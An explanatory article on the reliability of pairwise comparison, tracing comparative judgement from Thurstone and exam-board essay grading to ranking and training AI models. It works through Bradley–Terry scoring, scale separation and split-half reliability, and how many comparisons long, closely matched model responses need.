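# How Reliable Is Pairwise Comparison for Judging Long, Complex Model Responses?

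## Pairwise comparison in essay grading and in model evaluation

Pairwise comparison measures quality by having a person choose the better of two works. Suppose two AI models are asked for the evidence on whether heat pumps lower household bills in cold climates, and each writes a research report of about 3,000 words, with headings, figures and dozens of citations. A judge has perhaps half an hour to pick the better report, gives no marks and may not call a tie.

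AI developers collect choices like this one to rank and train their models. Exam boards and education researchers have used the same procedure for about three decades to assess essays, mathematics scripts and design portfolios. They call it comparative judgement, which means building a quality scale from many choices of the better of two works. Their experience should help anyone who compares long model responses, but how much of it carries over depends on two easily confused questions: whether another judge would have picked the same report, and whether the chosen report is really the better one.

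### From lifted weights to design portfolios

The method goes back to 1927, when the American psychologist Louis Thurstone published *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. Psychologists of the time studied how finely people can tell apart weights or shades of grey, where their judgments can be checked against physical measurements. Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that can't be measured physically, such as the excellence of handwriting.

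The way in was people's inconsistency. Someone who compares the same two similar specimens again and again will not always choose the same one. Thurstone supposed that a specimen makes a slightly different impression each time, scattered around a usual value, and that the person picks whichever specimen makes the higher impression at that moment. When two specimens lie far apart in quality, the choices nearly all go one way. When they lie close together, the choices split. The split therefore measures the distance:

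$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Here $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the positions of the two specimens on the scale, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are how much impressions of each one vary, and $r$ is the correlation between the two variations. The term $x_{12}$ is the share of choices that went to the first specimen, converted into standard deviations of a normal curve. If the two impressions vary independently, each by one unit, a 76% share puts the first specimen one unit above the second. Most users today replace the normal curve with a very similar one, which gives the Bradley–Terry model, the usual way of turning wins and losses into scores.

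British exam boards took up pairwise comparison in the 1990s to check whether the same grade represented the same standard at different boards. Bramley (2007), in *Paired comparison methods*, describes the usual arrangement, in which ten to twenty senior examiners met for two days and compared pairs of scripts that sat on the same grade boundary at different boards. Thurstone, by contrast, usually had more than 200 judges. The organisers allowed no ties, and sometimes told examiners who could not separate two scripts to toss a coin.

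*Let's stop marking exams* (Pollitt, 2004) goes much further and proposes replacing marking altogether. Exam boards split exams into small questions because markers agree better on them, then add up the marks. Pollitt objects that this forces question writers to drop questions they would like to ask, and that the sum of many small judgements is not guaranteed to equal a good overall judgement. He argues that it would be more direct to ask examiners for the overall judgement.

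Pairwise comparison was hard to run on paper because several judges have to see each work. In *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, Kimbell (2021) recalls an early trial in which six judges sat around a table with twenty portfolios and kept having to wait for one another. Putting the work online solved this. Kimbell's e-scape project at Goldsmiths, University of London, later collected 357 digital design and technology portfolios, each the product of seven hours' work, and 28 judges compared them on screen. In *Assessing mathematical problem solving using comparative judgement*, Jones, Swan and Pollitt then applied the method to mathematics, showing mathematics educators pairs of exam scripts and asking "which candidate is the more able mathematician".

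That question was the judges' only instruction. Judges in such exercises choose holistically, weighing the whole work against one broad criterion rather than awarding points from a list. Jones and Davies (2023), in *Comparative judgement in education research*, give an even shorter question from the assessment of pupils' writing: "The better writing?" A single choice gives little information about either work. Pooling many choices by several judges produces a scale that reflects their collective view of quality.

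### Why judges compare instead of marking

The original case for pairwise comparison is that people who score on an absolute scale may each interpret it differently, as Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) point out in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*. Written descriptions of each grade only partly help. Pollitt, drawing on the psychologist Donald Laming, argues that all judgement is comparison, so a marker who checks an essay against a grade description is comparing it with other essays they remember or imagine, and every marker remembers different ones. Showing two essays side by side at least gives all the judges the same thing to compare.

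For example, a lenient teacher might give two essays 70 and 64, while a strict teacher would give the same essays 58 and 52. If the strict teacher grades only the better essay and the lenient teacher grades only the weaker one, the weaker essay wins by 64 to 58. If either teacher had compared both essays, the better one would have won.

Bramley spells out the algebra, which comes from a 1978 paper by Andrich. Judge $J$'s impression of essay $A$ is the essay's quality $S_A$, less the judge's severity $F_J$, plus a random error $e_{JA}$. The choice between $A$ and $B$ depends on the difference between two such impressions:

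$$(S_A - F_J + e_{JA}) - (S_B - F_J + e_{JB}) = S_A - S_B + (e_{JA} - e_{JB})$$

The severity term has gone. It drops out because of how the judge does the task, and no statistical correction is necessary.

This is a real advantage, but only what a judge applies equally to both works cancels out. If a judge would add ten marks for a confident tone and only one essay has that tone, the comparison still favors that essay by ten marks. Bramley therefore makes it a condition of the method that judges share, to some extent, one idea of what makes a script better. Pooling many judges evens out random differences in taste but doesn't remove a bias they all share, and shared errors are a much bigger worry for research reports than for school essays.

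### The same choice in AI development

To rank models, a developer gives them the same prompts and asks judges which response is better. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of legal work, names GDPval, which covers professional tasks in several fields, and Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards as two prominent evaluations that rely on comparisons. Such a ranking is a system-level judgement because it pools results over many prompts to assess a model. A careless choice on one prompt hardly changes a ranking built on hundreds. Response-level judgement, such as deciding which of two reports is better, is more demanding because a single choice may be the only evidence available.

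Pairwise comparison is also used to train models. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person compared short stretches of an AI agent's behaviour, and those choices replaced the reward signal that a game or simulator normally supplies. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers apply the method to language models. They start with a model that can follow instructions and collect people's preferences between its responses. They use those preferences to train a reward model, which predicts which response people prefer. The reward model takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single score, and it is trained to score the preferred response above the rejected one. The developers then adjust the language model so that its responses get higher scores. The reward model is used in place of human judges, and it can score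 far more responses than any group of people could read.

Lambert describes this procedure as one part of a larger training process. Another part rewards the model on tasks whose answers a program can verify. Preferences mostly shape style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. Neither part suits long reports well, because no program can verify a whole report and its quality depends on much more than style.

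*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". The model learns whatever the judges were responding to. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a judge who rewards confidence when the answer is wrong. In a comparative judgement exercise, each essay is compared with many others, so an odd choice about it has a fair chance of standing out. But a typical entry in a preference dataset holds one prompt, one preferred response and one rejected response. If neither response appears again, nothing else in the data can show that the choice was odd.

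### Reliability, agreement and validity

In the earlier example of two reports on heat pumps, Report A states that heat pumps cut bills by 40% in cold climates and cites a study that found a 40% cut, but in a mild climate. Report B is duller to read but gets the evidence right. Ten judges read both reports without opening the study, and nine choose A.

The agreement rate is how often two judges make the same choice when comparing the same two texts. If nine of ten judges choose A, 36 of the 45 possible pairs of judges agree, so the agreement rate is 80%.

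Reliability is a property of a whole set of scores, not of a single pair of works. Kinnear and colleagues define it as the extent to which differences between the scores reflect genuine differences rather than measurement error. For Jones and Davies, it means that a different sample of judges from the same population would produce the same scale. Suppose ten judges compare forty reports and consistently favour the confident ones. A second panel with the same habits would put the reports in much the same order, so the scores would count as reliable. The "genuine differences" in Kinnear and colleagues' definition are therefore differences that judges consistently respond to, and these can include how confident a report sounds.

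Validity is whether the scores track the quality they are supposed to measure. If that quality is a sound account of the evidence, the nine judges chose wrongly, and adding more judges of the same kind would not have helped.

Low agreement between judges does not necessarily indicate a problem. When two reports are equally good, careful judges will split evenly, so any two of them will agree only half the time. Scores for a collection of reports that range from very poor to excellent can still be highly reliable, even if the collection contains many such pairs.

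The field's vocabulary can hide the difference between agreement and truth. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, Thurstone explains that the law of comparative judgement uses proportions of similar judgements, not correct ones, because it has no outside measure of correctness. Later writers have been less strict. *The Complexity of Assessing Student Work Using Comparative Judgment* (2017) calls a decision accurate when it matches the judges' combined final ranking. By that standard, the one judge who chose report B made an inaccurate decision.

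The usage is defensible for essays. Jones and colleagues ground the validity of comparative judgement in what the experts of a discipline value, and it is hard to define good writing except as what experienced readers recognise as good. But a figure in a research report is correct only if it matches what the study found, however the judges vote. Yang and colleagues point out that, in both fields, high agreement does not guarantee that judges are tracking quality, because they may all be relying on the same surface cues.

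### What changes when the item is a long model response

Length is the most visible difference between essay grading and model evaluation, though there is some overlap. Students had 25 minutes to write the essays in *The Complexity of Assessing Student Work Using Comparative Judgment*, so a judge could presumably read a pair in a few minutes. The two heat pump reports total 6,000 words, which would take 24 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, before any checking. But schools have compared long works too. Some of the mathematics scripts that Jones and colleagues used ran to 47 pages, and the e-scape portfolios held a full day's drawings, photographs and notes. Bramley had already noticed that comparison is harder for examiners, who have to read, than it was for Thurstone's judges, who could respond at once to what was in front of them.

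Hidden errors matter more. The essays in the 2017 study argued for an opinion on having children or on organ donation, and the judges were assessing skill in argument, which is visible on the page. Anyone who knows the mathematics can see the mistakes in a mathematics script. But even an expert cannot see the fault in report A without opening the study. A student who has misunderstood a topic will also often write about it confusingly, while a language model can write equally smooth sentences around a right figure and a wrong one. Jones and Davies defend comparative judgement for qualities that experts recognise when they see them, but advise against it for work that can be scored objectively. The method is therefore suited to judging a research report's clarity and good sense, but not its citations.

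Judges have to consult the sources to check the citations, and this kind of work was easier in the exam setting. Bramley's examiners studied the syllabuses and question papers beforehand and could use that preparation for every pair. In model evaluation, each new prompt can bring new material. One legal task in *JudgmentBench* requires a chart of the harms a witness alleged, taken word for word from the testimony transcript. To tell which of two charts is complete, a judge has to read the transcript, which may well be longer than both charts together, and that reading doesn't help with the next task.

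Model responses may also be closer in quality than pupils' essays. A year group usually includes weak and strong writers, so many of the pairs are easy to judge. Two responses to one prompt, from the same model or from two good ones, may differ only slightly, or differ a great deal in ways that roughly balance out. Jones and Davies state that the method needs works that differ on the criterion being judged, and that larger differences make the choice easier.

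The simplest and most widely used form of Thurstone's law of comparative judgment assumes that impressions of every specimen vary by the same amount. In *Psychophysical Analysis*, Thurstone warned that unequal variation becomes "a serious factor" when the specimens are less alike, and listed English compositions among the examples, along with sewing samples and oriental rugs. A handwriting specimen in German script, for instance, might provoke prejudices that have nothing to do with the handwriting. Thurstone was also unsure whether the law could be extended from one judge who repeats a comparison many times to a group of judges who each make it once. For English composition this was "not so certain", and it was safe only if the group was not split by prejudices for or against particular elements of the work. Model responses differ in many ways that could split judges. One report may put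 its findings in a table and another in continuous prose, or one may hedge every claim while the other states its claims firmly. Judges who disagree about these choices will disagree about the reports, even after reading both carefully.

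## How choices become scores, and how the scores' reliability is measured

The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a score and makes the outcome of a comparison depend only on the gap between two scores. If reports $W$ and $X$ have scores $\theta_W$ and $\theta_X$, the chance that a judge prefers $W$ is

$$P(W \text{ beats } X) = \frac{e^{\theta_W - \theta_X}}{1 + e^{\theta_W - \theta_X}}$$

These scores are measured in logits. Two reports with equal scores each win half the time. When the scores differ by 1 logit, the higher-scoring report wins 73% of the time. It wins 88% of the time with a gap of 2 logits and 95% with a gap of 3. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these percentages, so software usually sets the average score to zero. A report that scores 1.2 is therefore above average for its set, but the whole set may be poor.

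The formula has no term for the judge, so the choice of an expert who checks the sources counts the same as a random guess. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds a parameter for the reliability of each AI judge, meaning a language model that makes the comparisons, and estimates it from the comparisons alone, without human answers. That should help with erratic judges, but a judge that disagrees with the others because only it noticed an error would presumably look unreliable too.

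### From a table of wins to scores

Suppose ten judges each compare every pair among four reports, so each report appears in thirty comparisons. Each row shows how often one report beat each of the others.

| Report | Beat W | Beat X | Beat Y | Beat Z | Total wins | Score (logits) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | – | 7 | 9 | 10 | 26 | 1.61 | 0.56 |
| X | 3 | – | 7 | 9 | 19 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
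| Y | 1 | 3 | – | 7 | 11 | −0.54 | 0.46 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 3 | – | 4 | −1.61 | 0.56 |

Fitting the model means finding the scores at which every report's expected number of wins equals the number it actually won. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (Hamilton and Tawn, 2024) sets out the equations, which a computer solves by repeated adjustment. A reasonable first guess here is 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. With those scores, W's expected wins are 7.3 against X, 8.8 against Y and 9.5 against Z, a total of 25.6. W actually won 26, so its score has to go up a little. At the scores in the table, its expected wins are 7.4, 9.0 and 9.6, which add up to 26.

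For a given schedule of pairs, the scores depend only on how many comparisons each report won, not on which opponents it beat. If W beats X, X beats Y and Y beats W, each has one win and one loss, and reversing all three results would not change the scores. Such cycles are likely when judges focus on the citations in one pair and the writing in the next, and readers can't detect them from the scores alone.

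A score's standard error depends on how much information its comparisons provide. If the better report has a chance $p$ of winning, one comparison contributes $p(1-p)$ units of information. That is 0.25 for an even match but only about 0.10 when the better report wins 88% of the time, because an expected result adds little information. For W, ten comparisons with each opponent contribute $10 \times (0.19 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 3.2$ units. The standard error is one divided by the square root of this, or 0.56. X had closer matches, so it has more information, 4.7 units, and a smaller standard error. This calculation treats the other three scores as known, and software that estimates all four together will give somewhat different errors. A 95% interval for X would run from about −0.4 to 1.4, which is wide for a report that judges have compared thirty times.

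The method cannot give a finite score to a report that wins every comparison, because any finite score implies some chance of losing. Hamilton and Tawn reanalysed a study in which examiners compared 150 English essays from GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England take at about 16. The organisers paired the essays at random, and each essay appeared in about 13 comparisons. Eight essays won or lost all of theirs.

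Software handles such cases by pulling extreme results slightly towards the middle. The correction that Hamilton and Tawn found most common in comparative judgement would count ten wins out of ten as 9.7. Against opponents of average quality, that puts the essay about 3.5 logits above the mean, a figure that depends as much on the size of the correction as on the judges' decisions. The choice of correction also affects the spread of all the scores, and an exaggerated spread makes them look more reliable than they are. For the 150 essays, the estimated standard deviation ranged from 1.15 to 1.56 logits depending on the correction, while the original analysis, which apparently used none, had put it at 1.77.

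### Scale separation reliability

Identical items can get different scores by chance. If forty identical reports each went through ten comparisons, some would win seven and others three, and the model would give them different scores. Scale separation reliability (SSR) estimates how much of the variation in a set of scores is not due to this kind of chance.

An observed score is a true score plus an error. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the variances add up:

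$$\text{observed variance} = \text{true variance} + \text{error variance}$$

Nobody can see the errors themselves. But every item has a standard error, and the mean of the squared standard errors (MSE) is an estimate of the error variance. Subtracting it from the observed variance leaves the true variance, and SSR is the share that remains:

$$\text{SSR} = \frac{\text{observed variance} - \text{MSE}}{\text{observed variance}}$$

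Suppose the scores of forty reports have a variance of 4.8 and the mean squared standard error is 0.8. The true variance is then 4.0, and SSR is 4.0 / 4.8, or 0.83. Some papers instead use $G^2/(1+G^2)$, where $G$ is the standard deviation of the true scores divided by the typical error. Here $G^2$ is 4.0 / 0.8 = 5, so SSR is 5/6, again 0.83. Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues (2017), in *Scale Separation Reliability*, prove that the two formulas are always equal. Researchers usually accept an SSR above 0.7 and call one above 0.8 high.

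A true score here is the score the same kind of judges would produce with unlimited comparisons, so it includes any preference they share.

SSR also depends heavily on how much the items differ in quality. If the error variance is 0.25 and the true scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 logits, the true variance is 2.25 and SSR is 0.90. If the standard deviation is 0.5 logits instead, the true variance is 0.25 and SSR falls to 0.50, even though the judges are no worse. In practice the errors would be a little smaller for the closer set, because comparisons between evenly matched items are more informative, but SSR would still be much lower. An SSR from a year group's essays is therefore a poor guide to what the same number of comparisons would achieve with forty responses from two strong models.

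In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) criticize SSR for relying on a single best estimate of each score. They fit a Bayesian version of the model, which gives a range of plausible values for each item. Their measure, Posterior Separation Reliability, compares the spread of the items' average values with the uncertainty around them. In their simulations, it rose as the rankings became more accurate. Like SSR, it is calculated only from the judges' choices, so it can't show whether those choices were right.

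### Split-half reliability

A more direct test is whether another group of judges would produce the same scores. Recruiting a second panel is expensive, so researchers usually wait until the judges have finished and then divide them at random into two groups. They fit the Bradley–Terry model separately to each group's choices and calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores. Because the result depends partly on how the judges happen to be divided, researchers repeat the procedure, typically 100 or 1,000 times, and take the mean or median correlation as the split-half reliability. Ten judges can form two groups of five in 126 ways, so with a small panel researchers can try every division, as Verhavert and colleagues did.

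Researchers have to split the judges into two groups. With an ordinary test they could split the questions instead, but splitting a set of essays would break up many pairs and leave some essays with too few comparisons for a proper score.

Split-half reliability underestimates the reliability of the full panel's scores because each group makes only half of the comparisons. In the example of forty reports, the true variance was 4.0 and the error variance was 0.8. Halving the comparisons roughly doubles the error variance, to 1.6. The two groups' scores share only the true part, so the expected correlation between them is 4.0 / (4.0 + 1.6), or 0.71, while the reliability of the full panel's scores is 4.0 / (4.0 + 0.8), or 0.83.

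The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this. If $r$ is the correlation between the halves, the estimate for the full panel is

$$r_{\text{full}} = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

A correlation of 0.71 becomes 0.83, which recovers the figure for the whole panel, and 0.79 becomes 0.88. The formula was designed to predict the reliability of longer tests, and Kinnear and colleagues caution that its justification does not strictly apply to groups of judges. They still found that SSR was closer to the corrected values than to the uncorrected.

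### How closely the two coefficients agree

SSR comes from Rasch measurement, a way of analysing tests in which each observation is a person answering a question. Comparative judgement uses nearly the same mathematics, and researchers adopted SSR without first checking that it meant the same thing when judges compared essays with each other. Verhavert and colleagues checked this with data from 26 groups of judges, who had assessed work such as argumentative essays, job applicants' CVs and interior architects' mood boards. They calculated SSR from half of each group and compared it with the correlation between the two halves' scores.

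On average the two figures were close, which supports reading SSR as a forecast of how well an equally large panel would agree. For any one assessment, though, they could plausibly differ by as much as 0.3 in either direction. The halves were also not fully independent, because the software avoided sending out pairs that someone had already judged. Results were similar in the assessments where entirely separate panels judged the same work.

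Kinnear and colleagues assembled a much larger collection. They searched for papers published since 2010, found 102 that qualified, and asked the researchers for the original choices. They obtained data from 33 of those papers. Most researchers who replied without sending data said the data were no longer available. Kinnear and colleagues also received eight further reports through the same emails, for a total of 41 papers and 101 judging sessions. About three-quarters of the sessions came from education, and the rest included comparisons of coffee, Brazilian government ministries and images of solar eruptions. The median session had 40 items, and the median panel had 22 judges. Researchers who still have their data years later may run more careful studies than those who do not, so the collection could somewhat overstate the method's reliability.

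Kinnear and colleagues recalculated both coefficients from the raw choices, partly because some published SSRs may have been calculated with a faulty version of the formula. The median SSR was 0.91 and the median split-half reliability was 0.79. SSR exceeded the usual threshold of 0.7 in 96 of the 101 sessions, but split-half reliability did so in only 68. At one point they write that SSR tends to be lower than split-half reliability. This must be a slip, because their medians and discussion show the reverse.

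Most of the gap between the medians is expected from halving the data, since the Spearman–Brown correction raises 0.79 to 0.88. Some of the remainder may come from the 19 sessions that used adaptive pairing, which inflates SSR. In the 64 sessions that definitely did not use it, the two coefficients correlated at 0.86.

SSR and split-half reliability are highly correlated but not interchangeable. On the line that Kinnear and colleagues fitted to those 64 sessions, an SSR of 0.80 corresponds to an uncorrected split-half reliability of 0.58, and an SSR of 0.90 to 0.77. They propose that researchers require an SSR of at least 0.8 instead of 0.7. To compare panels of equal size, they calculated SSR from half of the judges in each session. This SSR was above 0.8 in 35 sessions, and in 32 of those (91%) the correlation between the halves was above 0.7. An SSR above 0.8 is therefore a fairly good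 sign that a similar panel's scores would correlate with the original scores at above 0.7.

The 91% is too high for an SSR that only just passes, such as 0.81. Of the 35 sessions, 26 had an SSR above 0.85, and 25 of these met the target. The other nine had an SSR between 0.80 and 0.85, and seven of them met it, though nine sessions are too few to give a firm rate.

### When judges hold different standards

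One of the 64 sessions, from an unpublished study with nine novice judges, had an SSR of 0.76 but a split-half reliability of only 0.26. Halving the data can't account for this gap, because the Spearman–Brown correction only raises 0.26 to 0.41. Kinnear and colleagues suspect that the panel was too small, since split-half reliability is particularly sensitive to differences of opinion. With only four or five judges in each half, one judge with unusual tastes can change that half's scores.

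SSR can miss such differences because the model treats every choice as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose one judge dislikes tables and sees the same table-heavy report in six comparisons. The judge may reject the report all six times for that reason, but the model counts the choices as six independent signs that the report is weak. The standard errors are then too small, and part of what looks like true variance comes from the tastes of that particular panel.

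In the earlier example, the forty reports had an observed variance of 4.8 and an error variance of 0.8. Suppose any similar panel would reproduce 3.0 of the remaining 4.0, and the other 1.0 comes from these particular judges' personal tastes. SSR is still 0.83, but a new panel of the same size would share only the 3.0, so its scores would correlate with the first panel's at 3.0 / 4.8, or about 0.63. Split-half reliability would detect this problem. Halving the panel doubles the variance from both error and personal taste, so the halves would correlate at 3.0 / (3.0 + 2.0 + 1.6), or 0.45, which the Spearman–Brown correction would raise to 0.63.

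Simulations also support this. In a simulation the researcher sets the true scores, and so can compare SSR with the actual reliability. In *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment*, Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma (2022) report from their earlier work that SSR can be too high when judges hold different standards, and perhaps also when the true variance is below 1 (a quality spread of less than 1 logit). Their 2022 simulations used more favourable conditions. Every simulated judge used the same standard, and the program chose pairs at random after an initial round that linked all the items. They varied the number of items from 20 to 100 and the true variance from 0 to 3.

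Even then, SSR was too high early on when the items differed little in quality. When all the items were equally good, it should have been zero, but with 30 items it stayed too high until each item had been compared about 25 times. With 20 items and a true variance of 0.5, it also started out too high. For larger spreads, SSR usually came out somewhat below the real reliability, which is safer than overestimating it. It was often accurate while the estimated variance of the scores was still too large. Individual runs could still overestimate reliability, especially with few comparisons.

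Crompvoets and colleagues conclude that SSR is usable when pairing is not adaptive, judges share a standard and the true variance is at least 1. With long model responses, judges may disagree about things like layout, and the spread in quality may be below 1 logit. An SSR of 0.8 is therefore probably less trustworthy for these responses than for school essays.

### What the coefficients cannot detect

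Split-half reliability is better than SSR at exposing individual differences, but it can miss a division between groups of judges. Suppose 50 of 100 judges favour reports with tables and the other 50 favour continuous prose. A random half will contain about 25 of each, so the two halves will produce similar, highly correlated scores. Those scores are a compromise that neither group would have given. Random splitting will not reveal the two groups, but a researcher who knows which judges belong to each can compare the groups' scores directly.

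An error that every judge makes does not lower either coefficient. If a third of the score variance that any similar panel would reproduce across the forty reports came from a shared liking for confident prose, SSR would still be 0.83 and the corrected split-half reliability would still be 0.63.

A single reliability coefficient reveals little about what judges value. In one assessment that Verhavert and colleagues analysed, nine professors of medicine compared students' written reflections on their internships, and their SSR was 0.77. When 35 lay people compared the same kind of work, theirs was 0.67, with more comparisons per item. The lay people's scale was only somewhat less reliable by this measure, but finding out whether they rewarded the same things as the professors would require comparing the two sets of scores.

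If each response in a preference dataset appears in only one pair, developers cannot calculate either coefficient for individual responses, because the pairs have no responses in common. They can still score the models by treating each model as an item. Splitting the judges then tests whether other people would rank the models in the same order on those prompts. Testing whether different prompts would change the order requires splitting the prompts as well.

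## How many comparisons each item needs

If judges make 400 comparisons among 40 research reports, there are 10 comparisons per report, but each report appears in 20 on average because every comparison involves two reports. Researchers use both counts, often in nearly the same words, and anyone who confuses them will plan half or twice as much judging as the source intended. The number of comparisons an item appears in is more useful because it measures how much evidence there is about that item.

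### The published recommendations

Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues (2019) analysed 49 assessments in *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* and concluded that reaching an SSR of 0.70 takes 10 to 14 comparisons per item, and reaching 0.90 takes 26 to 37. Crompvoets and colleagues recommend at least 41 comparisons per item. Kinnear and colleagues, who had the largest collection of judging sessions, state in their abstract that ten are generally enough.

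Kinnear and colleagues recommend that each item appear in at least 20 comparisons. Each comparison involves two items, so they suggest a total of ten times the number of items. For forty reports, that means 400 comparisons; a total of 200 would have each report appear in only ten.

RM Compare's *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar*, a blog post from the makers of a comparative judgement program, contrasts "10 comparisons per item" with the older figure of 26 to 37 and advises users to plan around the lower number. The two figures are in different units, because the older one counts the comparisons in which an item appears. A user who followed this advice would start with half the comparisons that Kinnear and colleagues recommend.

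In the same unit, the recommendations are much closer:

| Source | Comparisons per item | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Verhavert and colleagues | 10–14 | SSR of 0.70 |
| Kinnear and colleagues | 20 or more | SSR of at least 0.80 |
| Verhavert and colleagues | 26–37 | SSR of 0.90 |
| Crompvoets and colleagues | 41 or more | SSR close to the true reliability |

Kinnear and colleagues call their advice more lenient than that of the earlier meta-analysis. Most of the difference comes from their target reliability, which is 0.80 instead of 0.90.

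The figure of 41 is instead the number of comparisons each item needs before SSR itself is trustworthy. In simulations, Crompvoets and colleagues measured how many comparisons it took for SSR to fall no more than 0.10 below the true reliability in 95% of runs. It took 16 per item with 50 items and a true variance of 1.59, which they consider realistic for school essays, and 41 with 20 items and a true variance of 0.5. They recommend 41, the strictest figure, because nobody knows the true variance in advance. A margin of 0.05 would raise it to 72, and a margin of 0.03 to 112.

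They also tried to adapt a rule from ordinary testing of 200 answers per question. Depending on how they converted it, this became 200 or 400 comparisons per item, and in their simulations both appeared excessive for most purposes.

The recommendation of 20 comparisons per item is less secure than it looks. Across the 64 sessions without adaptive pairing that Kinnear and colleagues analysed, the number of comparisons per item explained only 28% of the variation in SSR and 27% of the variation in split-half reliability. On their fitted lines, 20 comparisons per item corresponds to an SSR of about 0.85 but an uncorrected split-half reliability of only about 0.65. Split-half reliability reaches 0.70 at about 40 comparisons per item.

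They may also intend 40 comparisons per item for unfamiliar uses of the method, such as judging work that is difficult to assess. For these uses, they advise researchers to report split-half reliability as well as SSR. Their instructions are inconsistent, because they set a minimum of 20 comparisons per item but tell researchers to multiply the number of items by 20, which would produce 40 per item. Long model responses are both unfamiliar and difficult to judge, so it is safer to assume they mean 40.

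### Why the answer depends on quality spread

Much of the variation that the number of comparisons leaves unexplained probably comes from how far apart the items are. If each item appears in $n$ comparisons, the squared standard error of its score is roughly

$$SE^2 \approx \frac{1}{n \times \text{average } p(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the chance that the better item wins. If $\sigma$ is the quality spread, the true variance is $\sigma^2$ and SSR is about $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + SE^2)$.

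If forty reports have a standard deviation of 2 logits and are paired at random, many pairs are one-sided, and $p(1-p)$ averages about 0.12. Ten comparisons per report therefore provide 1.2 units of information about each, for a squared error of 1 / 1.2, or 0.83. The true variance is 4, so SSR is 4 / 4.83, or 0.83.

If the spread is only 0.5 logits, most pairs are close, so the average of $p(1-p)$ rises to about 0.22 and the squared error falls to 0.45. But the true variance falls much further, from 4 to 0.25, so SSR is 0.25 / 0.70, or about 0.36.

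| Quality spread (logits) | Average $p(1-p)$ | SSR after 10 comparisons per item | Comparisons per item for SSR 0.80 | Comparisons per item for SSR 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 71 | 160 |
| 1.0 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 22 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 12 | 27 |
| 2.0 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 8 | 19 |

For a given spread, the number of comparisons each item needs is proportional to SSR / (1 − SSR). This ratio is 4 at an SSR of 0.80 and 9 at 0.90, so reaching 0.90 takes more than twice as many comparisons as reaching 0.80.

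The 2019 meta-analysis gives 26 to 37 comparisons per item for an SSR of 0.90, which by this approximation corresponds to a spread of about 1.2 to 1.6 logits. The 10 to 14 it gives for 0.70 correspond to about 1.0 to 1.2. For their simulations, Crompvoets and colleagues took a realistic variance of 1.59, a spread of 1.26, from a set of pupils' argumentative essays. The usual recommendations therefore suit sets of work with a spread of a little over 1 logit. Forty responses from two strong models could easily have a spread of 0.5. Reaching an SSR of 0.80 would then take about 1,400 comparisons in total. Forty responses form only 780 different pairs, so judges would have to compare each pair nearly twice on average.

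The approximation is optimistic. It treats the opponents' scores as known, although they also contain errors. It uses one average for all items, although the best and worst items are in mostly one-sided comparisons and have much larger errors than the rest. It also assumes that judges share a standard and that every choice is independent evidence.

*The Accuracy and Efficiency of a Reference-Based Adaptive Selection Algorithm* (Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer, 2022) describes a session in which 15 examiners compared economics essays from the International Baccalaureate, a school-leaving qualification, with pairings that did not depend on earlier results. SSR was 0.50 after 8 comparisons per essay, 0.70 after 10, 0.80 after 13 and 0.91 after 30. The final scores imply a true spread of about 2 logits, for which the approximation predicts 0.79, 0.83, 0.86 and 0.94. The prediction is close after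 30 comparisons but far too high after 8, when many essays had probably won or lost almost all their comparisons, which leaves their scores very uncertain. The figures in the table are therefore best treated as minimums, especially those below about 15.

### Spread depends on the judges too

A spread in logits depends on the judges as well as the items. If judges often choose differently on the same pair, the better item wins less often, and the model places the two items closer together. The same forty reports will therefore have a wider spread when consistent experts compare them than when hurried or inexpert judges do.

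In three sessions from the collection of Kinnear and colleagues, members of the public compared cold-brew coffees, ice creams and pizzas by taste. SSR stayed below 0.80 even though each product appeared in more than 100 comparisons. The approximation above implies that the spread was less than about 0.4 logits. The products may have tasted quite different, but people disagree about what tastes good, so no product won consistently. Disagreement about how reports should be laid out could have the same effect.

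A small pilot can overestimate the spread, because with few comparisons chance exaggerates the differences between items. In the economics session, the standard deviation of the estimated scores was 2.75 logits after 8 comparisons per essay and 2.13 after 30. Crompvoets and colleagues found that accurate estimates of the variance took between 24 and 119 comparisons per item on average, depending on the number of items and their true variance. The case that needed the most was again 20 items with a true variance of 0.5. If a pilot gives an estimated spread of 1.5 logits after ten comparisons per response, the true spread may well be smaller.

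System-level rankings are less demanding because the item is a whole model. Suppose five models answer 200 prompts, and judges compare every pair of responses to each prompt once. Each model then appears in 800 comparisons. Even if the models' spread is only 0.3 logits, the approximation gives an SSR of about 0.95. But each response appears in only four comparisons, far too few to score it individually, and the 0.95 applies only to these 200 prompts.

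### Longer essays with a narrower range

There is little direct evidence on how text length affects the number of comparisons each item needs. The most relevant is in *Is CJ a valid, reliable form of L2 writing assessment*, which reports two University of Louvain studies of argumentative essays written in English as a second language. Earlier studies of such writing had mostly used texts of 250 words or fewer, from writers with a wide range of ability. The Louvain researchers chose longer essays from writers in a narrower range, mostly upper-intermediate to advanced.

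In the first study, 69 judges compared 48 essays on a single question, averaging 569 words. SSR passed 0.70 after 18 comparisons per essay and 0.80 after 25. In the second study, 65 judges compared 50 essays on five different questions, averaging 610 words. SSR passed 0.70 after 13 comparisons per essay and 0.80 after 20. Both studies ended with an SSR of 0.82.

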